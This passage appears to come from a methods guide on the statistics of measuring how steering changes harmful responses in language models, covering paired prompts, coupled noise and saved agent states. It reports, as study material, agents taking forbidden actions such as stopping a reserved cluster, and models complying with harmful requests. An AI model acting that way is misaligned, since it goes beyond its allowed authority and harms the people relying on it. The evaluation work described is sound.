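Harmful requests that differ in substance are hard to collect, so researchers may increase N by rewording the ones they have. Paraphrases of one request violate the independence assumption behind the formulas above, because if steering makes a model comply with one wording, it will probably have a similar effect on the others.

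Suppose an experiment uses 20 requests in ten wordings each, and steering changes the model's responses from harmless to harmful on all ten wordings of a single request. The 200 prompts then give ten discordant pairs, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002. But only one of the 20 requests was affected, which is no evidence of a general effect.

Miller measured how much accounting for related questions can change the standard error of a single model's score. MGSM asks the same 250 maths questions in ten languages, and its standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points, when the translations of each question were treated as a group. The standard error tripled on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. In simulations with 250 groups, Mandujano Reyes found that the correct standard error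 was 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one, which ignores the groups. The ratio was largest for big groups of strongly related questions.

To account for related prompts in a paired comparison, researchers subtract the average effect from each prompt's measured difference to get its deviation. They add up the deviations within each group and square each group's total. They then sum these squares, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts to get the standard error. The standard error rises when prompts in a group respond alike, because their deviations add up before squaring. If the responses are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the usual standard error.

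A simpler option is to treat each group as a single observation. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tests prompts for detecting manipulated face images, using three image pairs from each of 40 people. In one comparison, the better prompt won on 15 image pairs and lost on none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.00006. Those wins came from 13 people, with ties for the other 27. Counting people instead of image pairs gives a p-value of 0.0002, so the grouping made little difference here. For its main measure of uncertainty, the study resampled people, which keeps each person's images together.

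Repeated responses to the same prompt also form a group, so the calculation should use one average difference per prompt if the claim is about harmful requests in general. It can count each response separately only if the claim is limited to those exact prompts.

### When harm is rare

Pairing on prompts helps less with rare harm, and how much less depends on how the harm is spread. Suppose that each prompt gets one response in each condition and that the intervention multiplies every prompt's harm rate by r, so r = 0.5 means halving. With separate prompts, the variance is close to (1 + r)E[p], because the variance of a rare yes-or-no outcome is almost equal to its rate. Pairing removes 2Cov(p, rp), or 2r × Var(p). If the average rate is very low, Var(p) is close to E[p²], the average of the squared rates. The share of the variance that pairing removes is therefore about

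2r/(1 + r) × E[p²]/E[p].

If a prompt produces a harmful response, E[p²]/E[p] is the probability that it produces another when sampled again. This repeat rate is high if a few prompts produce most of the harmful responses and low if those responses are spread thinly over many prompts.

In the running example, an intervention halves an average harm rate of 0.1%, so the first factor is two thirds. The table shows how many prompts the experiment needs if the model responds to each prompt once in each condition.

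| Where the harm occurs | Repeat rate | Variance removed by pairing | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a rate of 0.1% | 0.1% | None | 47,000 |
| 1% of prompts have a rate of 10% | 10% | 7% | 44,000 |
| 0.1% of prompts always fail | 100% | 67% | 16,000 |

In the last case, 16,000 prompts would include about 16 that always fail without the intervention. The intervention would prevent harm on about half of them, giving about eight discordant pairs, all in the same direction. The count would reach the minimum of six about 80% of the time. In the first case, a harmful response to a prompt in one condition doesn't help predict whether the same prompt will fail in the other, so matching the prompts has no benefit.

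If the intervention eliminates harm, r is zero and pairing has no benefit, because the steered condition has no harmful responses to match with those in the unsteered condition. Pairing is most useful for detecting small changes.

Real harm rates are probably between the extremes in the table. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled five responses from Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, to each of 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark. About 180 responses (0.63%) were unsafe, and they came from only 84 prompts. If failures rarely repeated, they would have come from nearly 180 prompts. These counts imply a repeat rate of roughly 39% to 66%, depending on how the rates vary among the failing prompts. If harm in the running example were equally concentrated, pairing would remove 26% to 44% of the variance, and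 the experiment would need about 26,000 to 35,000 prompts.

This may overstate the saving, because a judge that repeatedly mislabels the same kind of harmless answer makes failures look more concentrated than they are. Broadwater and Broadwater checked 200 responses by hand and agreed with their automated judge on 80% of them.

Researchers rarely have tens of thousands of distinct harmful requests, so they have to sample several responses to each. If 1% of prompts have a harm rate of 10%, ten responses to each of 5,100 prompts provide the same power as one response to each of 44,000. The total number of responses rises by about 16%, to 51,000 in each condition. With fewer than about 780 prompts, no number of responses per prompt would support a claim about the wider population, because the sample would contain too few of the prompts that produce harmful responses. For 200 prompts with the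 same mix of rates, about 216 responses per prompt in each condition would support a claim about those 200 alone.

### Choosing prompts because the model failed on them

Testing an intervention only on prompts to which the untouched model responded harmfully in an earlier run can make a useless intervention look highly effective. This selection is an obvious way to reduce the number of responses needed, because most responses in these designs go to prompts that almost never elicit harm.

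Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a harm rate of 1%. The untouched model answers each prompt once and gives about ten harmful responses. The researchers then rerun those ten prompts with an intervention that has no effect. Each prompt still has a harm rate of 1%, so the expected number of harmful responses is 0.1, and the intervention appears to have removed 99% of the harm. In about nine out of ten such experiments, the second run will produce no harmful responses. All ten pairs will then be discordant in the same direction, and McNemar's test will give a p-value of 0.002.

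This is regression to the mean. The ten prompts entered the experiment because of an unlucky draw, and a second draw is unlikely to repeat it. When harm rates differ between prompts, an intervention with no effect appears to remove a share of the harm equal to one minus the repeat rate. For the Gemma data, that share would be between about 34% and 61% after selection on a single response. The bias disappears if harm comes only from prompts that always produce harmful responses. It is worst when harm is spread thinly across many prompts, which is also when pairing helps least.

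The opposite error can occur when researchers test whether a vector causes harm using only requests that the untouched model refused. In the same example, 990 prompts had no recorded harm. Rerunning them with a vector that has no effect would produce about ten harmful responses, and the vector would appear to have caused all of them. *The Instability of Safety* estimates that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, so some of the requests recorded as refused would have drawn harmful responses on another attempt. A related bias can arise when researchers choose an agent run to branch from because it ended badly.

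The remedy is to draw new responses in both conditions after choosing the prompts, and to exclude the responses used for selection from the comparison. If the researchers in the example drew 100 new responses to each of the ten selected prompts in both conditions, they would expect about ten harmful responses in each condition and would correctly find no effect. Broadwater and Broadwater did this when they measured how often failures recur. They selected prompts that failed at least once in five responses and tested them in a separate run of 150 responses per prompt. Of the 84 prompts Gemma had failed on, eight produced no failures in the 150 new responses.

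Fresh samples give an unbiased result for the selected prompts, but not for the whole set. Gemma had not failed in five attempts on 5,610 prompts, but it failed on 214 of them in the longer run. An intervention might affect those prompts differently. To estimate the average effect over the whole set, researchers also have to sample some of the unselected prompts and weight the two groups by their sizes. They can sample more heavily where harm seems likely, provided the weights account for it. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier to rank the prompts with no recorded failures by risk. For Gemma, the top tenth of the ranking contained 18.7% of the prompts on which it later failed, compared with 10% expected by chance.

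Screening can greatly reduce the number of responses needed if the researchers only want to make a claim about the selected prompts. Suppose again that 1% of prompts have a harm rate of 10% and the rest never fail. Sampling five responses from the untouched model for each of 5,000 prompts, or 25,000 in all, would identify about 20 of the 50 prompts that can fail. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% on those 20 prompts would then take about 430 fresh responses in each condition, or 22 per prompt. The total is about 26,000 responses, compared with 88,000 for the paired design without screening. The researchers also need to screen only once. They can test each further intervention on the same 20 prompts with about 430 responses, plus a new set from the untouched model if they want the comparisons to be independent.

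## The same random numbers in both conditions: coupled token generation

Even when both conditions use the same prompts, random token choices add noise to the comparison. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over more responses, or they can use the same random numbers to choose tokens in both conditions, which requires no extra responses.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this coupled generation and illustrate it with two identical copies of one model. A researcher who doesn't know the copies are identical and samples from each separately will get different answers to some questions, and will need many responses to establish that neither copy is better. With shared random numbers, the copies produce the same text, so the difference is zero from the first response. A model with a weak steering vector is nearly a copy of the model without it, so some of the benefit may carry over.

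### How Gumbel noise picks a token

Several methods sample tokens according to the model's probabilities, and coupling usually uses one that adds random noise. The model computes a log-probability for every token in its vocabulary. For each token, the sampler draws a separate random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u), which follows the Gumbel distribution. It adds this noise to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total.

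In the example below, a model has three possible first tokens, and a steering vector makes "Sure" more probable. Both conditions use the same noise.

| Token | Noise | Probability without steering | Total | Probability with steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | −0.4 | 90% | **−0.5** | 80% | −0.6 |
| "I" | 0.2 | 8% | −2.3 | 10% | −2.1 |
| "Sure" | 2.5 | 2% | −1.4 | 10% | **0.2** |

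The unsteered model picks "Sorry" and the steered one picks "Sure". This draw is unusual, since noise of 2.5 or higher occurs only about 8% of the time. With a more typical value for "Sure", such as 0.6, both would have picked "Sorry". Over many draws, the two conditions pick the same token 89.5% of the time with shared noise and 73% with separate noise.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, use an equivalent rule that makes it easier to see why each token is chosen with the correct probability. They divide each token's −ln u by its probability and pick the token with the smallest result. This amounts to a race in which each token has a random finishing time, and doubling a token's probability halves its finishing time. The chance that a token finishes first is exactly its probability. Steering speeds some tokens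 up and slows others down but leaves the random numbers unchanged, so the winner changes only if another token overtakes it.

A token can replace the winner only if its probability has risen relative to the winner's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability, and not every sampler has it. A common alternative lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token on which a single random number lands. If three tokens have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the number 0.65 lands on the third. If steering changes the probabilities to 40%, 30% and 30%, the same number lands on the second, although the second and third tokens are still equally probable. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that the result depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary. They cite parallel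 work by Chatzi and colleagues, in which Gumbel noise kept pairs of texts more alike than the line method did.

PyTorch's default sampler implements the Gumbel method, so in the simplest case researchers only have to start both conditions from the same random seed. They can also store the noise and replay it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that does this to generate variants of student writing. It records the noise behind a reference text, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise, so that the new text resembles the old one. A setting controls how strongly the replayed noise acts, but researchers measuring a harm rate have to leave the noise at its original scale, because rescaling Gumbel noise is the same as changing the temperature.

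### What shared noise saved in comparisons between models

On a given prompt, Corvelo Benz and colleagues' main identity is

Var(separate draws) = Var(shared draws) + 2Cov,

where each variance is that of the difference between the two outcomes, and Cov is their covariance under shared noise. If the same noise tends to make both responses harmful or both harmless, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. In the formula for the variance of a paired difference, the sampling term p(1−p) + q(1−q) becomes p(1−p) + q(1−q) − 2Cov, and the term for differences between prompts does not change. The paper states the identity for prompts drawn at random. There the covariance has to mean the average covariance within a prompt, because matching the prompts has already removed the part that comes from some prompts being harder than others.

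The standard error still comes from the spread of the per-prompt differences, which already reflects whatever covariance the shared noise has produced.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the covariance is positive in two situations, both limited to single-token answers. In the first, only two answers are possible, both models give each a nonzero probability, and the sampler has counterfactual stability. In the second, the answer can be any token in the vocabulary, exactly one token is correct, the sampler uses Gumbel noise, and the two models' token probabilities are close enough. The proof gives no usable figure for how close they must be.

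Their experiments used MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions across many subjects. They told the models to reply with a single letter and ran each question ten times with different seeds. On the college computer science questions, they compared Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters. They treated the difference measured from 1,000 samples as the true value and checked how far estimates from smaller subsets were from it. To reach an average error of about 3.4 percentage points, they needed 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with separate noise.

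The saving reached 75% for very similar models, such as an eight-billion-parameter Llama and a copy with its weights stored at lower precision, so the comparison needed only a quarter as many responses. For very different models, the outcomes were almost uncorrelated, and sharing the noise made no difference.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested eight of Alibaba's Qwen models in pairs and counted how many pairs needed at least 10% fewer samples with shared noise.

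| Test | Form of the answer | Pairs that saved at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, college computer science | One letter | About 40% |
| GSM8K, school maths | One number | About 61% |
| HumanEval, programming | A complete function | About 32% |

The test with the longest answers has the lowest share, but the one-letter test does not have the highest, so answer length cannot be the only influence.

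All of these experiments compared models with different weights. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect shared noise to save the most samples when comparing versions of the same pretrained model, and a model with and without a steering vector fits that description well. But they did not test that case, and no published test appears to have measured the savings for any internal intervention.

### Replaying noise through a steered model

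The closest experiment is by Ravfogel and colleagues, who wanted to know how a particular text would have read if an altered model had written it. They gave GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had each model generate up to 25 more tokens. They then had altered versions of the model generate text using the same random noise that was behind each original continuation. Two versions used steering, one to shift the model's activations on texts about men to match those on texts about women, and the other aimed at making the model more truthful. In other versions they changed the weights, either through instruction tuning or with MEMIT, which edits a single fact, such as the location of the Louvre.

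The procedure infers the noise after the model has written its response, instead of recording it during generation. It uses the fact that the chosen token must have had the highest total of log-probability and noise at every step. It draws a plausible value for that highest total, draws every other token's total from the range below it, and subtracts the log-probabilities to get the noise. Researchers can apply this to any saved response, even if the random numbers weren't saved.

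Wikipedia sentences have little to do with the location of the Louvre, so an intervention as narrow as intended would have left nearly all the continuations unchanged. The two MEMIT edits came fairly close, changing the text by 10% to 15% in edit distance, the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other. Steering changed more of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues print five randomly chosen pairs of texts for each altered model. Eight of the ten pairs for the MEMIT edits are identical, but none of the fifteen pairs for the steered models are, and many of those diverge within a few words of the prompt. In one pair, the unsteered Llama 3 places a moth of the family Crambidae in Sri Lanka, and the steered model places it in New Guinea.

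The five "truthful" pairs are weaker evidence than the other ten. The steered model appears to have been an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, while the original texts came from the base version, so the differences within these pairs probably reflect both steering and instruction tuning. The ten gender-steering pairs, which do not have this problem, suggest that an ordinary steering intervention can make two texts diverge within 25 tokens, even on prompts unrelated to its purpose. However, Ravfogel and colleagues measured edit distance, not harm, and two very different texts can both be harmless or both be harmful.

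### The most that coupling can save when harm is rare

Under perfect coupling, every random draw that leads to harm in the safer condition also leads to harm in the other. If the harm rates are p and q, the two outcomes differ with probability |p−q|, always in the same direction. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise achieves this when the response is a single token with only two possible values.

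For rare harm, the variance of the difference between two independent responses is about p + q. Perfect coupling lowers it to about |p−q|, and the number of pairs needed for 80% power falls to

n = 7.85/|p−q|.

| Harm rate without and with the intervention | Responses per condition, separate draws | Responses per condition, perfect coupling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.09% | 1,490,000 | 78,500 | 19-fold |
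| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 15,700 | 3-fold |
| 0.1% and 0% | 7,800 | 7,800 | None |
| 0.1% and 10% | 73 | 71 | Almost none |

Like pairing on prompts, coupling helps most when the intervention has a small effect, and it doesn't help at all when the intervention eliminates harm. If an intervention reduces harm by a tenth, nine in ten of the responses that are harmful without it can also be harmful with it, and these cancel when we subtract one harm rate from the other. Coupling also helps very little when a vector multiplies the harm rate by a hundred, but that comparison needs few responses anyway.

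The 15,700 pairs in the running example equal the number of prompts it would need without coupling if a few prompts always failed and the rest never did. The numbers match because a prompt and a fixed set of random numbers together determine the response.

Real coupling of long responses will fall short of this limit by an amount that depends on the overlap, which is the share of harmful responses in the safer condition whose partner in the other condition is also harmful. When an intervention halves a low rate of harmful responses, the variance falls by a fraction equal to two thirds of the overlap.

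| Overlap | Pairs needed in the running example |
|---|---|
| None | 47,000 |
| 25% | 39,000 |
| 50% | 31,000 |
| 100% | 15,700 |

Even with an overlap of one half, which may be optimistic, the experiment would still need 62,000 responses in total.

### How agreement decays with length

The chance that two responses match depends on how much the intervention changes each token's probabilities. The total variation distance, δ, is a standard measure of that change and equals half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, the changes were 10, 2 and 8 points, so δ is 10%.

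No method can make two samplers with different probabilities agree more than 1−δ of the time. Daliri and colleagues prove that samplers sharing Gumbel noise agree at least (1−δ)/(1+δ) of the time. The samplers therefore disagree at most 2δ/(1+δ) of the time, which is less than twice the minimum possible rate, δ.

A simpler scheme, which Daliri and colleagues call Weighted MinHash, shows where the fraction comes from. If the two sets of probabilities are drawn as overlaid bar charts, the area under both sets of bars is 1−δ, and the area under at least one set is 1+δ. The scheme throws darts at random, and each sampler takes the token from the first dart that lands under its own bars. The first dart to land under any bar lands under both sets with probability (1−δ)/(1+δ), in which case both samplers take the same token. Daliri and colleagues show that Gumbel noise makes the samplers agree at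 least as often as this scheme does for every pair of distributions. With only two possible tokens, Gumbel noise reaches the maximum of 1−δ.

Two responses are identical only if the two conditions produce the same token at every position. If δ is the same at every position, the probability that two responses of T tokens are identical lies between [(1−δ)/(1+δ)]ᵀ and (1−δ)ᵀ.

| Change per token (δ) | Identical after 25 tokens | After 300 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
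|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95–98% | 55–74% | 14–37% |
| 1% | 61–78% | 0.25–5% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 8–28% | Almost none | Almost none |

The upper figures are probably closer to practice. Daliri and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with a 2-billion-parameter one on real text, and Gumbel noise often made them agree nearly as much as any method could. Researchers can also reach the upper figures exactly by running the two conditions side by side. The untouched model draws a token. The altered model accepts it with a probability equal to the token's probability under the altered model divided by its probability under the untouched model, or always if that ratio is above one. If the altered model rejects the token, it draws another from the tokens that the intervention made more probable, in proportion to their gains. This doesn't bias either harm rate, but the two models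 have to process the same text in step, which is harder to set up than a shared seed.

According to the table, if gender steering in the Wikipedia experiment had changed each token's probabilities by 1%, at least six in ten 25-token continuations should have stayed the same. None of the ten printed pairs matched, so the typical change was probably several times larger. With changes of that size, almost no 300-token responses would be identical in both conditions.

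Real interventions change some tokens more than others, and their changes add up along the response. A vector that changes one token's probabilities by 30% and leaves the other 299 unchanged would keep 54% to 70% of the responses identical. A change of 1% at each of the 300 tokens would keep at most 5% identical. Shared noise should therefore work better for an intervention that acts on a few tokens, such as ablating a feature that is inactive in most of the text, than for a vector added at every token.

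Once the texts differ, the shared noise loses most of its effect. The noise for the fortieth token still favours the same vocabulary entries, but the two models are partway through different sentences. The outcomes can still agree if the early tokens largely settle whether the model refuses or complies. The coupling then only has to last until that decision, which could come long before the end of the response.

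We can make a rough estimate for the running example by assuming that harmful responses overlap as often as whole texts coincide and that each response is 300 tokens long. With a change of 0.1% per token, the experiment would need between 24,000 and 30,000 pairs instead of 47,000. With a change of 1% per token, it would need at least about 46,000.

Wang is sceptical of fixing the seed. He notes that, unlike lowering the temperature, it preserves the average score, but he calls it brittle and says it works only on the exact same model. The 40% saving between Llama models of different sizes shows that this claim is too strong for one-letter answers. For long responses the claim is nearly true, and averaging several responses per prompt, which Wang prefers, is more dependable. Researchers can also combine the two methods by drawing several pairs of responses per prompt and sharing the noise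 within each pair.

A small pilot can show whether coupling is likely to help before anyone has seen a harmful response. Researchers can generate a few hundred pairs of responses with shared noise, then record how many pairs are identical and at which token the others first differ. If nearly all of them differ within the first few tokens, researchers should plan for the sample size they would need with separate draws.

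### Flipped responses and win rates

Sharing the noise leaves each condition's harm rate unchanged but changes how many individual responses appear to flip. In the table, a model gives harmful responses to a prompt 22% of the time without an intervention and 11% with it.

| How the responses are paired | Harmful only without | Harmful only with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 19.6% | 8.6% | 11% |
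| Perfect coupling | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| Opposite coupling, with no overlap | 22% | 11% | 11% |

A researcher who used separate draws might report that the intervention had turned 8.6% of responses harmful, while one who used perfect coupling might report that it had never made a response worse. Both results would reflect how the draws were paired. More data cannot settle the matter because, as Ravfogel and colleagues explain, two sampling mechanisms can agree on every observable probability and still disagree about what would have happened to a particular response. The difference in harm rates is the same in all three rows, so it is the figure to report. Researchers can compare harm rates prompt by prompt to find out whether an intervention makes responses to some prompts worse.

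Win rates have the same weakness. Many evaluations show a judge two responses to the same question and count how often each model's response wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues did this for six Llama models on 500 questions from users of a public chatbot site, with ten seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. With separate noise, an eight-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit copy, which has less precise weights, tied for first place with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. Shared noise also produced more ties, 24% more between these two, because similar models then often wrote similar responses.

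The paper suggests that the rankings under shared noise are perhaps more intuitive. The Llama result fits, since one would expect the original to be at least as good as a compressed copy. But in the Qwen results, shared noise broke a similar tie in favour of the 8-bit copy, and among the Mistral models it placed two compressed copies above the original. The rankings under shared noise were therefore more decisive, but not necessarily more correct.

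The same problem would affect a steering experiment in which a judge decides which of two responses is more harmful. If each response is simply harmful or harmless, wins minus losses equals the difference in harm rates however the responses are paired. With graded judgements, wins minus losses can depend on the pairing.

Replaying only the harmful responses produces a more serious error. A researcher with a log of harmful responses might recover the noise behind each one, replay it with the intervention and count how many responses are still harmful. If a control vector had no effect on the harm rate but changed each token's probabilities by 1%, at most 5% of 300-token responses would be unchanged. If harm were rare on every prompt and the remaining responses behaved like new draws, nearly all of them would be harmless, and the vector would appear to remove about 95% of the harm. This is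 the same regression to the mean that occurs when researchers select prompts on which the model failed. The replay also misses every draw that was harmless before and would become harmful. An unbiased comparison has to include all the draws, most of which are harmless in both conditions.

### Seeds and rounding

Both conditions should use the same seed for a given prompt, and each prompt should have its own seed. If a script resets the seed to the same value before every prompt, every response is generated from the same sequence of random numbers, so random variation that should differ between prompts affects them all together.

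In an extreme case, the model has the same first-token probabilities on all 1,000 prompts, begins with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and gives a harmful response whenever it does. With a new seed for each prompt, the experiment would produce about one harmful response. With one seed for all prompts, it would produce none 99.9% of the time and 1,000 the rest of the time. The expected number is still one, but the experiment contains only one random draw, and the usual standard error would not reflect that.

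Milder cases also make the reported standard error too small. If the errors on any two prompts have a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of an average over 1,000 prompts is 11 times what the usual formula gives, and the true standard error is more than three times the reported one. Researchers can avoid this by deriving each seed from the prompt and the repeat number, and using it once in each condition.

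Matching seeds also requires the computer to do the same arithmetic in both runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 0.1 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves zero, while 1,000 − 1,000 + 0.1 gives 0.1. The server-load effect that Thinking Machines traced arises because the order of the sums can change with the number of requests in a batch. With shared noise, a tiny change in the log-probabilities matters only when two tokens have nearly equal totals, but one different token is enough to make the texts diverge. If rounding changed each token's probabilities by 0.01%, between 3% and 6% of pairs of 300-token responses would diverge even with no intervention.

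Steering experiments are especially prone to this problem. Researchers often run the untouched model in fast serving software and the steered one in a slower program that gives access to the activations. Even within one program, steered responses may end sooner or later than unsteered ones, which changes the batch size for the responses still being generated. Random rounding differences only weaken the coupling, but a consistent difference between two programs could also bias the comparison, and using the same random numbers would not correct that bias.

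Researchers can preserve the coupling by running both conditions on the same hardware, in the same program and with a fixed batch size, or by using software whose results do not depend on the batch. They can check the set-up by running the steering code at strength zero with the original seeds. Every response should match the unsteered model's token for token, and the share that differs shows how much of the coupling is lost without any intervention.

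## The same starting point in agent runs: branching from a saved state

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a command line. Giving two runs of an agent the same prompt and random numbers does little to keep them alike, because once the agent issues a different command in one run, it gets back different information and faces a different situation from then on.

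Runs of the same task often end differently even with no intervention. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) reports on data from coding agents that attempted each task five times with unchanged settings. In three such set-ups, 13% to 14% of pairs of runs on the same task received different grades. An intervention with no effect would therefore appear to change the outcome of about one task in seven.

Researchers can run the agent without the intervention until just before the decision of interest, save its state, and restore that state several times. They then continue some of the copies with the intervention and some without it. All the copies share the same past, so events before the branch can't contribute to the difference between the two groups.

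### What the saved state has to contain

Restarting an agent run from the same point requires more than a transcript of the conversation. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which tests how coding agents cope with changes in the middle of a task, saves the agent's history and files, the state of the program that controls the agent, the available tools, the system settings and the step counters. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) adds the internal state of the simulated user the agent is talking to.

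The copies also must not affect each other. If one continuation deletes a file, the file must still be there for the next one. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that isolates local files and processes, but it can isolate a remote service only if that service supports separate branches. Its rollback restores the environment but keeps the agent's memory of failed attempts. That helps an agent recover from a mistake, but in an experiment it would give later continuations information that earlier ones lacked, so researchers must also restore the agent's context.

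### Steering just before an unauthorized action

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) used saved states to test whether steering stops agents from taking unauthorized actions. They ran four open models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B and gpt-oss-20b. The agents worked with mock tools on tasks built from 24 templates, such as cutting a cloud bill or deploying an update. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, which decides whether a critical action is allowed. In one example, the agent can meet its budget by stopping a computing cluster, but then reads that another team has reserved it and nobody may stop it.

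To build the steering vector, the researchers sampled several continuations from each saved state and sorted them by whether they broke the rule. For each state that produced both kinds, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations, then averaged these differences across states. Because both groups start from the same state, the subject of the task largely cancels out. A vector built from separate runs would combine the decision to break a rule with unrelated differences between the runs.

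The steering step changes the activations h to h + αgu, where u is the resulting direction scaled to length one and g is the average gap between the two groups along it, so α = 1 moves the activations by one average gap. The researchers added the vector at five layers, starting at the last token before the new turn, and left the activations for earlier text unchanged. Using separate development states, they chose the α that reduced violations the most while meeting three conditions. Progress on authorized tasks could fall by no more than ten percentage points, the software had to be able to parse the tool calls, and the vector had to do better than a random direction of equal size.

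For the main test they saved about 200 states per model (184 for Qwen), each just before a turn in which the original run had broken the rule. From each state they sampled two new turns with the same random seed, one with steering and one without.

The fresh unsteered draws were essential. Every original run had violated at this point, but when the models repeated the turn without steering, Gemma violated 41% of the time, gpt-oss 68.5%, Qwen 26.6% and Muse 17.5%. If Fayyazi and colleagues had compared the steered turns with the original ones, an intervention that did nothing would have appeared to prevent 59% of Gemma's violations and 82.5% of Muse's. This is regression to the mean, which also affects prompts chosen because a model failed on them.

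Steering every repeated turn at α = 1 reduced the violation rate from 41% to 16.5% for Gemma and from 68.5% to 57.5% for gpt-oss. The random direction broke every turn on Gemma, so it gives no violation rate to compare with these. The steering vector clearly does less damage than a random vector of the same size, but this comparison can't show whether a disturbance that didn't break the turns would also have reduced violations.

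In the authorized versions of the tasks, Gemma did the work or asked for approval in 89% of turns without steering, but in only 58.5% when every turn was steered at the strength chosen for the later tests. Qwen's share fell from 84% to 35%. Some of the fall in violations may therefore reflect a general reluctance to act. The other two models' shares fell by five points or less.

To limit this side effect, the researchers added a gate. It computes a score from the agent's activations after the agent has written its reasoning and before it writes the tool call. The agent rewrites the turn with steering only if the score is above a threshold. With the gate, Gemma's violations fell from 41% to 5.5%, while progress on authorized turns fell only to 81.5%. Gated steering removed the violation at 71 of the 200 states and introduced no new ones.

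### How much branching saves

Harm is far more common at the saved states than in whole runs. After reading the decisive fact, the agents broke the rule in only 2% to 13% of runs. The table uses the sample-size formula for separate samples to show how many runs or continuations each condition needs to detect a halving of either rate.

| Model | Violations in whole runs | Runs needed | Violations from saved states | Continuations needed |
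|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 13% | 320 | 41% | 76 |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 900 | 68.5% | 30 |
| Muse | 3% | 1,530 | 17.5% | 230 |
| Qwen | 2% | 2,320 | 26.6% | 138 |

The continuations are also shorter than whole runs. But researchers have to find the states first, and at a rate of 2%, collecting 200 of them takes about 10,000 runs. Like screening prompts, this is worthwhile mainly when researchers reuse the states to test many interventions.

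Matching the two conditions state by state reduces the variance further. Compared with two independent samples, pairing lowered the variance by roughly a quarter for Gemma and Qwen, half for Muse and nearly two thirds for gpt-oss. These figures are calculated from the numbers of violations that gated steering removed and introduced. The reduction was smallest where steering removed most of the violations, as it is when researchers pair on prompts. Part of the reduction comes from the gate, which leaves a turn unchanged when it does not fire.

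The p-values in the study are probably too small. For Gemma it reports 8 × 10⁻²² from McNemar's test, which treats the 200 states as independent although they come from at most 24 templates. Gemma's split of 71 to 0 would still be hard to explain by chance, but Muse's split of 20 to 4 could more easily be due to chance.

One continuation per condition is rarely the best choice when states are hard to find. A saved state plays the same role as a prompt in the earlier variance formula, so Var(d) is now the variance of the true effect between states. Let S be the sampling variance with one continuation in each condition. If finding a state costs F steps and each continuation costs c, the most efficient number of continuations per condition is

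K = √(F × S/[2c × Var(d)]).

Suppose finding a state takes 500 steps, a continuation takes five, S is 0.3 and Var(d) is 0.03. Then K is about 22. Sampling 22 continuations per condition from each state gives the same precision as sampling one, with about a fifth of the total computation.

### A single recorded run as the baseline

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, show what happens without fresh untouched continuations. They call their method steering, but it changes the text the agent reads, not its activations. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open models on three sets of tasks. For each run, they replayed the recorded steps up to some point, inserted a message such as a critique or a suggested next action, and let the agent finish. Repeating this at every step except the last, with four kinds of message, gave about 82,000 continuations.

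They measured the effect of a message as the score of the new run minus the score of the recorded one. If the recorded run succeeded, it already has the highest possible score, so the effect "can only be zero or negative", as they acknowledge. On tasks involving simulated apps, when they inserted a message at a random step of a successful run, the average score fell by up to 14 points for one model and 32 for the other. Some of that drop may not come from the messages, because an agent that succeeded once can fail when it tries again.

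Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time from some step, and adding a message there makes no difference. The message will appear to lower the success rate by 20 points in runs recorded as successes (from 100% to 80%) and raise it by 80 points in runs recorded as failures (from 0% to 80%). These errors cancel in an average over all recorded runs (0.8 × −20 + 0.2 × 80 = 0), so the bias arises when researchers analyse successes and failures separately or choose which runs to alter based on signs that they will fail.

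A single recorded outcome also adds noise that running more steered continuations cannot remove. If harm has a 50% chance in both conditions, the difference in harm rate between ten steered continuations and one recorded outcome has a variance of 0.275. Replacing the recorded outcome with ten fresh untouched continuations reduces the variance to 0.05.

Li and colleagues trained a monitor to decide when a message would help. On a set of household tasks in a text-based game, letting the monitor revise finished runs raised one model's success rate from 74.5% to 85.2%, a gain of 10.7 points. To check their main results, they used a "bare rewind", which returns to the same step and continues without a message. Subtracting the change produced by the bare rewind reduced that model's gain to 5.0 points and the other model's from 25.9 points to 17.3.

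A monitor trained only to choose where to rewind, with no message, gained up to 9.4 points. That gain is useful for completing tasks, since a second attempt at a failing task may succeed, but it isn't an effect of the message. The agents ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so in principle a rewind should have reproduced the recorded run exactly. It didn't, possibly because of the rounding differences that also make shared random numbers less effective.

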